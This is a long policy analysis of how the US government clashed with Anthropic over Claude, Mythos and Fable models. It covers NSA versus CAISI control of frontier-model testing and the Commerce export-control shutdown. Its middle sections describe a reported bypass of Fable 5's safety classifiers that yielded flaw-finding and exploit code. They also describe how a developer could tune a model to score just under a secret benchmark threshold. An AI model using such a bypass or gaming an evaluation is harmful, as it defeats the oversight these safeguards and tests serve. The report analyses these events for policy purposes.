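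The Pentagon removed Claude faster from its own computers. By August, unnamed officials said it had replaced Claude on close to 100 per cent of the military systems that had used it and had removed Anthropic's tools from Maven, its targeting software. In a CNBC interview on November 20, Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His statement does not rule out the NSA's experiments with Mythos.

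### What the contradiction did to defensive work

The ban seems to have done little harm to defensive work at the NSA, because the agency had an exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that senior NSA officials had argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. A recently departed senior official said that ending its use would have been "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Richard Ledgett had used about disclosing every software flaw. Officials who wanted to keep the model had reason to stress its value, and outsiders cannot check how much it helped without published results.

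CISA's exclusion probably mattered more, because companies look to it for advice on which threats to deal with first. Large organisations with access to Mythos could test their own systems, but a small water company or hospital was unlikely to be among the first 40 with access. CISA could pass on what Anthropic had told it at the briefing, but could not run the model to check those claims or see which kinds of equipment were most exposed.

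It is less clear that the Pentagon's dispute caused this gap. CISA is part of Homeland Security, whose leaders ordered Anthropic's tools blocked across the department in early March. But Lin's injunction came before Mythos was released, and by April Anthropic could do business with civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Anthropic decided which organisations received the model first. The dispute may have made CISA slower to ask, but its staff losses and Anthropic's choices could explain the gap just as well.

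The clearest disruption was in March, when agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Lin's order does not specify what the work was or whether the pause delayed anything important.

Most of the evidence needed to judge whether the NSA's exception was wise is secret. The agency has not published which flaws Mythos found, how many the agency reported to software makers, or how many it kept for spying. It is unclear whether other departments reviewed these flaws under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which exempts some sensitive operations.

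The terms of the NSA's access are also unknown, including whether Anthropic's limit on surveillance applies and whether the model runs on the agency's own computers. No official has publicly said who approved the exception. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would work on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

The Pentagon could reasonably have argued that a model's refusal is more dangerous in battle than in a search for software flaws. An analyst whose model refuses a request can try another, but a refusal during a battle could get soldiers killed. That is a reason to keep Claude out of weapons and combat systems, but it does not justify removing it from every military computer. Before using the Title 10 power, Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones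 the Pentagon had considered. Lin found no sign that it had considered any.

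## Who tests frontier models: a civilian office or the NSA

In April 2026, when CAISI was testing Mythos Preview, it was AI companies' main contact for voluntary government testing of their models. In June, President Trump gave the NSA's director the main say over which models are good enough at hacking to need early government attention, and within days CAISI lost much of its public role.

### How the work was divided in 2024

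President Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 divided the testing of frontier models by type of danger. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, became the main contact for companies that volunteered their models, and was to check whether those models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other risks. The NSA's AI Security Center was to develop classified tests of how much a model could help someone break into computers, and the Energy Department was to develop classified tests for nuclear and radiological dangers.

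If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally pass the finding to the developer. A company could therefore deal with one civilian office while agencies with the relevant secrets ran the most sensitive tests. The institute and the NSA would both test models' hacking ability, so each might catch what the other missed, but neither could stop a company from releasing a model.

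The Trump administration kept much of this arrangement at first. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* says the center's new tasks included developing and running evaluations with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. CAISI was also to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Lutnick promised that the government would not regulate AI models.

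### What the June order says

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, is largely about fixing computer systems before AI models help someone break into them. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives for civilian federal networks. It also directed CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That could narrow the gap in access that existed in April, when even CISA reportedly couldn't use Mythos. The order directed the Treasury to consult the NSA and CISA and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

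Section 3 of the order covers testing. It relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing models.

| Task | Who does it | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber skills | Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director | White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science and technology adviser; Commerce, through the NIST director |
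| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, science and technology adviser, CISA director, other Pentagon officials |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, with AI developers | The White House officials and Commerce, as for the benchmark |
| Select "trusted partners" to receive a model early | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

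The order does not make clear whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model crosses it, or does both. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* takes the decision to be about the threshold, while Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to be about the individual model. Either way, the director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement.

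The order never mentions CAISI. The Commerce Department advises on the benchmark through NIST, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult the department when deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still do much of the technical work, because the order lets the three lead departments coordinate with other agencies. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role, but it would have that role only as long as the lead departments wanted its help.

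A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The rules for this access protect the developer's trade secrets and limit how officials use the model.

The order calls the review framework voluntary and adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Reports that the review is mandatory are wrong, and may stem from an early draft that Tom's Hardware says would have made it compulsory. In May, Trump also abandoned a version that had allowed the government 90 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes that decision to fears that the order would make American AI less competitive.

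The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, who may have the model for weeks before the public does. Some summaries also get this timing wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, for example, places the 30 days before the model's general release.

The clause against licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3. It does not take away their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the government used against Anthropic ten days later. Companies also have practical reasons to take part. One that stays out loses the chance to help choose who receives its model early, and it may antagonize an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the AI companies probably cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more.

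The NSA formally gained the power to judge a model's cyber capabilities. It still needs the developer's consent to access the model before release, and the order gives it no power to stop the release.

### How CAISI lost its public role

In April, before the order, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials thought he lost the post because of the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

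On May 5 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that CAISI already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that the new agreements allowed tests in classified settings and that companies also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. Testers need such versions to learn what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

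Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department gave no public explanation, but the Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order. The removal did not cancel any agreement, and CAISI continued to test models.

In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in testing. Other officials were upset with Cairncross and thought the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, worried less about who ran the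 tests than about an overzealous process slowing companies down.

The White House said in early August that the testing framework was finished, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing its assessments in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Members of Congress had been asking since August why publication had stopped.

NIST's website still lists CAISI's guidance for AI developers and its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, so the AP's statement that the office has "stopped publishing its research" goes slightly too far. In October, CAISI also joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. But a hospital or a bank cannot use these practices to judge how dangerous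 a particular new model is, which the public assessments could have helped it do.

By the time of the October guidance, the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's order on the term. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but the informal arrangement is a poor one, because Congress has no document to examine and CAISI has no lasting claim on anyone's attention.

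The NSA's new role explains only part of CAISI's weakness. No law has ever required companies or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings. It tested Fable 5 a few days before the government forced the model offline, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer also reports that CAISI had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this summer. The loss of CAISI's public reports is more clearly a result of the struggle over who should run the testing.

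### The testing programme since August

The government has disclosed little about how it tests models under the order. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework for early access is unclassified, but the White House has refused to publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework.

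One rule did become public in August, when the White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters, or weights, anyone can download and alter. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a test before release is especially valuable. But the exclusion may be realistic, since developers such as DeepSeek are unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model.

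On August 27 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to several developers. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency as having a key role in the new testing programme. Besides testing models, Kosiba wanted the NSA to acquire and use the technology faster. He would not identify the companies or confirm that any of them had given the agency an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

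The same report says access could mean using a service on a company's computers, running the model in a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The choice affects who has custody of the model. A company that hosts the model can watch for misuse and cut off the NSA's access. If the agency runs its own copy, the company may have little more than a contract to rely on, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon ran Claude.

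*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on December 6, gives the fullest account of what happened next, though it relies mostly on unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the process to a secret regulatory regime.

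He does not identify the models or the legal power officials used. If he is right, the review has become much closer to licensing than the order allows. A company could cite the clause against licensing and release its model anyway, but it would be defying the agencies that may soon decide whether to buy from it or restrict its exports. His account would be easier to assess if the government published even a yearly count of the models it reviewed and the delays it requested.

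### What a secret benchmark protects

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Some tasks may also involve unpatched flaws, and publishing them would help criminals. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, so that its score no longer reflected its general ability. The developer could also tune the model to score just below the threshold.

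But secrecy also makes mistakes in the benchmark harder to find. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model has to complete 60 per cent of them to count as a covered frontier model. One model completes 55 and is not designated. If 15 of the tasks it failed were faulty and rejected every correct solution, the model completed 55 of 85 fair tasks, or about 65 per cent, and should have been covered. Outside researchers who could run the same tasks might spot the fault within weeks. If the benchmark is classified, only the few people cleared to see the tasks can correct it, and some of them may have written the tasks.

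This matters in practice because experts have not settled how to test AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Similarly, a hacking test that records only whether the model broke in could miss that it attacked the wrong computer first.

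The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide whether to share them. Hickok points out that it does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. Even cybersecurity staff at companies that run power or water systems may never learn the results.

De Mooy argues that the government could publish the threshold and keep the test methods secret. Export rules worked this way for decades. They specified the encryption key length or hardware performance at which a product became controlled, while the government's methods of assessing products stayed classified. This would give companies fair notice, but an AI threshold would be harder for them to apply. A manufacturer can count the bits in an encryption key, but a company has to test its model to find out whether it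 can break into a well-defended network. A published threshold for AI would therefore need some public sample tasks to be of much use.

A civilian tester that finds a danger can usually warn the public, while an intelligence agency may prefer to keep it secret. The main evidence on whether the NSA would keep such a finding secret comes from December 2, when the agency told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, another reprinted Journal report. The government did not describe the weaknesses, and an official would not say which companies had found them.

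The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Three days after the warning, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected.

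The warning counts in the NSA's favour. The agency breaks foreign codes and so has an interest in weak encryption, yet it told everybody to upgrade, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. But after thieves took EternalBlue, it warned only Microsoft, as far as the public record shows.

The delay is harder to assess. VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since summer, and that officials had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The NSA already recommended the newer encryption for other reasons, so the delay may have done little harm. But an organisation that put off an expensive upgrade this autumn did so without knowing that the risk had grown.

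### Which agency is the better judge

The NSA's best qualification is that it knows which techniques foreign hackers already use, so it can tell whether a model would give them something new. It also has secure computers and a large staff with clearances, so a developer may reasonably worry less about Chinese spies stealing an unreleased model from the NSA than from a small office with little money.

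VandeHei goes further and exaggerates by calling the NSA the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the top models (attacking them to find their weaknesses). CAISI had carried out dozens of evaluations, and Transformer reports that its technical staff is widely considered among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI did not have enough staff or computing power to test the models rigorously, at least compared with the companies that make them.

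The strongest objection to NSA leadership is that the agency wants to use the models it judges. In the spring, General Joshua Rudd set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report, says most of the technical expertise would come from the NSA's AI Security Center. Biden had directed the same centre, in his memorandum, to test models for cyber dangers.

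The NSA was also using Anthropic's newer model, but *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 23 that some of the agency's offices had lost access. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times had reported that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. That goes well beyond the "experimental" use that unnamed officials described in August, and no official has publicly said which account is right.

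An agency in this position might designate too many models, because a designation can bring up to 30 days of early access to a powerful new tool. It might also say little about a danger that it hopes to exploit. If testers let a model search real software, the model may find flaws that the NSA would rather keep than report. The order addresses part of this problem by calling for limits on how the government uses a model during early access. Since the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether those limits forbid intelligence operations or merely protect the developer's trade secrets.

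A civilian office has no hacking operations to supply, and it can publish results and work with researchers who have no clearance. It can also look for a wider range of dangers. The benchmark in the June order measures only cyber skills, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at helping make a biological weapon would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Trump memorandum of June 5 reinforces this narrow focus. According to Hindustan Times, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

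CAISI is not a neutral judge either. Its parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with telling a leading American company to delay a product. OpenAI's support for CAISI may reflect respect for its testers, but companies also have reason to prefer an office that cannot stop them. The White House removed CAISI's director in four days and suppressed its reports in June, so the office's civilian status has given it little independence.

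The arguments for the NSA are good reasons for it to run many of the secret cyber tests, but not for it to have the final say on the results or for CAISI to stop publishing. Under the 2024 arrangement, the NSA could already test models' hacking abilities without being the main judge of the models, and the administration has not publicly explained why that arrangement was inadequate.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

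Britain has kept its main tester of frontier models in a civilian department and given it close ties to the intelligence services. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, belongs to the government's science and technology department. It works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer.

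This arrangement lets the institute draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise without letting them judge the models. It also gave the British agencies their access to Mythos. But the institute is close enough to GCHQ that a disagreement over a model GCHQ wanted to use could test the institute's independence.

The institute also has much more money than CAISI. The Associated Press says that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer says that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ because Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer's figure better reflects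 what CAISI can spend now, but the loan is temporary, so the AP's figure is the better guide to its funding afterwards.

The difference seems to show in the results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The companies chose what to include, and CAISI may have reported some of its findings privately. Still, a foreign government's testers received the public credit for examining American models. The two offices have agreed to share research and tests, and NIST lists at least one joint exercise, so CAISI has probably benefited from some of the British work.

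More money alone would not give CAISI the same influence as the British institute, AISI, whose influence comes largely from the ministers and agencies that listen to it. AISI cannot block a release or order a company to submit a model. It also depends on American companies for access to most of the models it tests, so it could have much less to test if Washington restricted that access.

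## The Commerce Department's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so in June 2026 it switched the models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating both models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Washington apparently did not intend to cut the institute off. A law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

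### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, while Fable 5 was open to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

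Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources who said Jassy had mentioned the problem on a call about something else and officials had sent him to Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites another source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials were already asking about the model before Amazon reported the problem.

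On Friday, June 12, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Amodei joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow, but did not agree to withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

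Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies, which numbered over 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1 while still working with the government on access for Mythos 5's other partners in the United States and abroad.

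### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The Commerce Department never possessed the models, which ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. It could stop them only because Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties for disobeying.

Export controls usually restrict what a company sends abroad, but under the "deemed export" rule a company can also break them without sending anything out of the country. If it shares controlled technology with a foreigner in an American office, the law treats this as sending the technology to the country the foreigner comes from. The rule does not count citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons, so a German engineer in Seattle could have used Fable 5 with permanent residence but not on a temporary work visa. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped repair the fault.

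The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even a list of its American customers would not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's software. Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, depended on Anthropic's models, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada.

A complete shutdown of Mythos 5 was probably avoidable. Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, and the letter of June 26 restored it by listing approved organisations and exempting their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce could have attached a similar list to the first letter, which would have let some defenders keep using the model. No such list was practical for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had made available to hundreds of millions of people.

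### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce can send one confidentially and without public consultation. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The letter did not identify any such use of the models. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

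The legal dispute is about what, if anything, crosses a border when someone in Paris types a question into a model in Virginia. The model's weights, its internal parameters, stay in Virginia. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export law, but a control on them would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them, not to ordinary users.

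The model's answer does go to Paris. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. But the letter required a licence for the models themselves, even when a user only wanted help writing to a landlord.

Commerce therefore has to argue that access alone is an export, and its own past guidance makes that difficult. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover remote use.

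Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than it seems to, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. That comparison is less persuasive if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code.

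Rozenshtein found the government's authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the text was public. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The critics seem to be right about ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people the order affected.

No court has settled the question. Legion sued on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It had good reason not to sue, because it was negotiating with the officials who could restore access to its product. Commerce could still send another company the same kind of letter.

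### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, the president's adviser, said publicly that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it. White House officials had asked the NSA to help review Amazon's findings. The NSA replied that it was possible to strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a reposted Wired report. The agency has not published its analysis.

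Anthropic says that the bypass led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All the models it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic's first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned the flaws but not the exploit code.

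If Anthropic's comparison is right, these results gave attackers almost nothing new. But the comparison does not show what else the bypass might have unlocked. Anthropic argues that it unlocked very little, because the classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin and the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. The NSA reportedly took a much broader view of what the bypass unlocked. Settling the question would require testing the bypass on more dangerous tasks, and neither side has published such a test.

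Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, provided the closest thing to an outside check. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she did not claim to have repeated the experiments.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the improved ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI, which had stopped publishing its assessments that month, has not confirmed this, so the only public source for the researchers' opinion is the company whose product they tested. Safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one serious gap, so CAISI's reported view does not necessarily contradict the NSA's.

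To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Outsiders have not verified that figure or Amazon's original finding. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

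The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. It concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it does not explain why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards by design. Officials gave reporters two other reasons:

- One told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.
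- A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

The second probably refers to a dispute from a few weeks earlier. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then disclosed that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass. It is therefore unclear how much this suspicion contributed to the order, though it would explain the inclusion of Mythos 5 better than the bypass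 does.

### Who influenced the decision

Lutnick signed the letter because export controls belong to his department, but the pressure for it seems to have come largely from outside Commerce. Most of what is known about the talks comes from anonymous sources.

| Person or office | Reported part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Told Bessent about the bypass | Anonymous sources, several outlets |
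| At least five other companies | Called senior officials on June 11 and 12 | Anonymous sources, Axios |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Led the response to Mythos and urged Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 | Anonymous sources, Herrera and Nolan; Cai and Haslett |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Joined the calls and rejected Amodei's arguments | Anonymous sources, Cai and Haslett |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Attended the meeting on the morning of June 12 | Anonymous sources, Cai and Haslett |
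| NSA | Reviewed Amazon's findings | Anonymous sources, reposted Wired report; Cai and Haslett |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Joined the calls and signed the letter | Anonymous sources for the calls; published letter |
| CAISI | Tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown | Transformer, which says it "seems" to have done so |

CAISI apparently had little influence on the order, even though its own department issued it. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials on the Monday after the shutdown, according to Transformer.

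The NSA's opinion carried much more weight. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that after consulting the agency, officials felt they had "proof". But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. The agency was therefore assessing the evidence for a measure it already supported. Its technical judgement may still have been correct, but a second opinion from CAISI would have helped guard against bias.

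Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. They thus played a large part in both the closure and the reversal, though neither runs Commerce, which holds the legal power.

### Precaution or improvisation

Officials had some good reasons to act before they were certain. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were unusually good at breaking into computers, and WannaCry had shown how much damage an attack can do in a day. The company would not pause Fable 5 while the government investigated. A shutdown was also easier to reverse than with most dangerous machines, because Anthropic still held the model and could switch it back on.

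These reasons justify a pause of a few days for Fable 5. They are weaker grounds for 18 days of controls, since by the second week both sides had the report and the model and could have compared results. Once the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test their laser, they needed only two days to do it. Training and checking a new classifier would have taken time, but Fable 5 did not have to stay offline in the meantime if weaker models could do the same work.

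Much of the delay came from the lack of a settled procedure. Nobody had decided how serious a bypass had to be before the government could recall a model, which agency's tests would count, or what evidence the company was entitled to see. President Trump's June 2 order had set up only voluntary testing, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported an official's complaint that Anthropic had failed to "honor" it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the government for setting aside its own framework and using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

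Afterwards Anthropic began drafting a common scale for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale. But Amodei was saying that the bypass was narrow while the officials were saying that it existed, and even an imperfect scale would have made them argue about the same thing.

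The evidence that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic caused the order is weaker. Sacks and an unnamed White House official both denied it. The published accounts of the calls do not name any Pentagon official, and the White House had been repairing its relations with the company since April. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the NSA belongs to his department. Judge Lin later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, which makes the suspicion reasonable but does not prove that Commerce acted for the same reason.

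Mistrust probably affected the decision less directly. Sources told Axios that Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages" and that the solution might be a change of attitude. An official who already thinks a company is arrogant is likely to take a technical objection as more arrogance. The order therefore looks like a defensible precaution that became too broad and lasted too long because officials had to improvise it with a company they distrusted.

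Even a well-run shutdown would have gained only a little time. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the problem is the general growth of AI capabilities, not any one model. A few weeks could still have helped defenders repair known flaws, but the first order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it to find flaws.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

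On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would give a preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners approved by the government. OpenAI was acting at the administration's request and expected to release the model more widely in the coming weeks, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The administration later approved the wider release.

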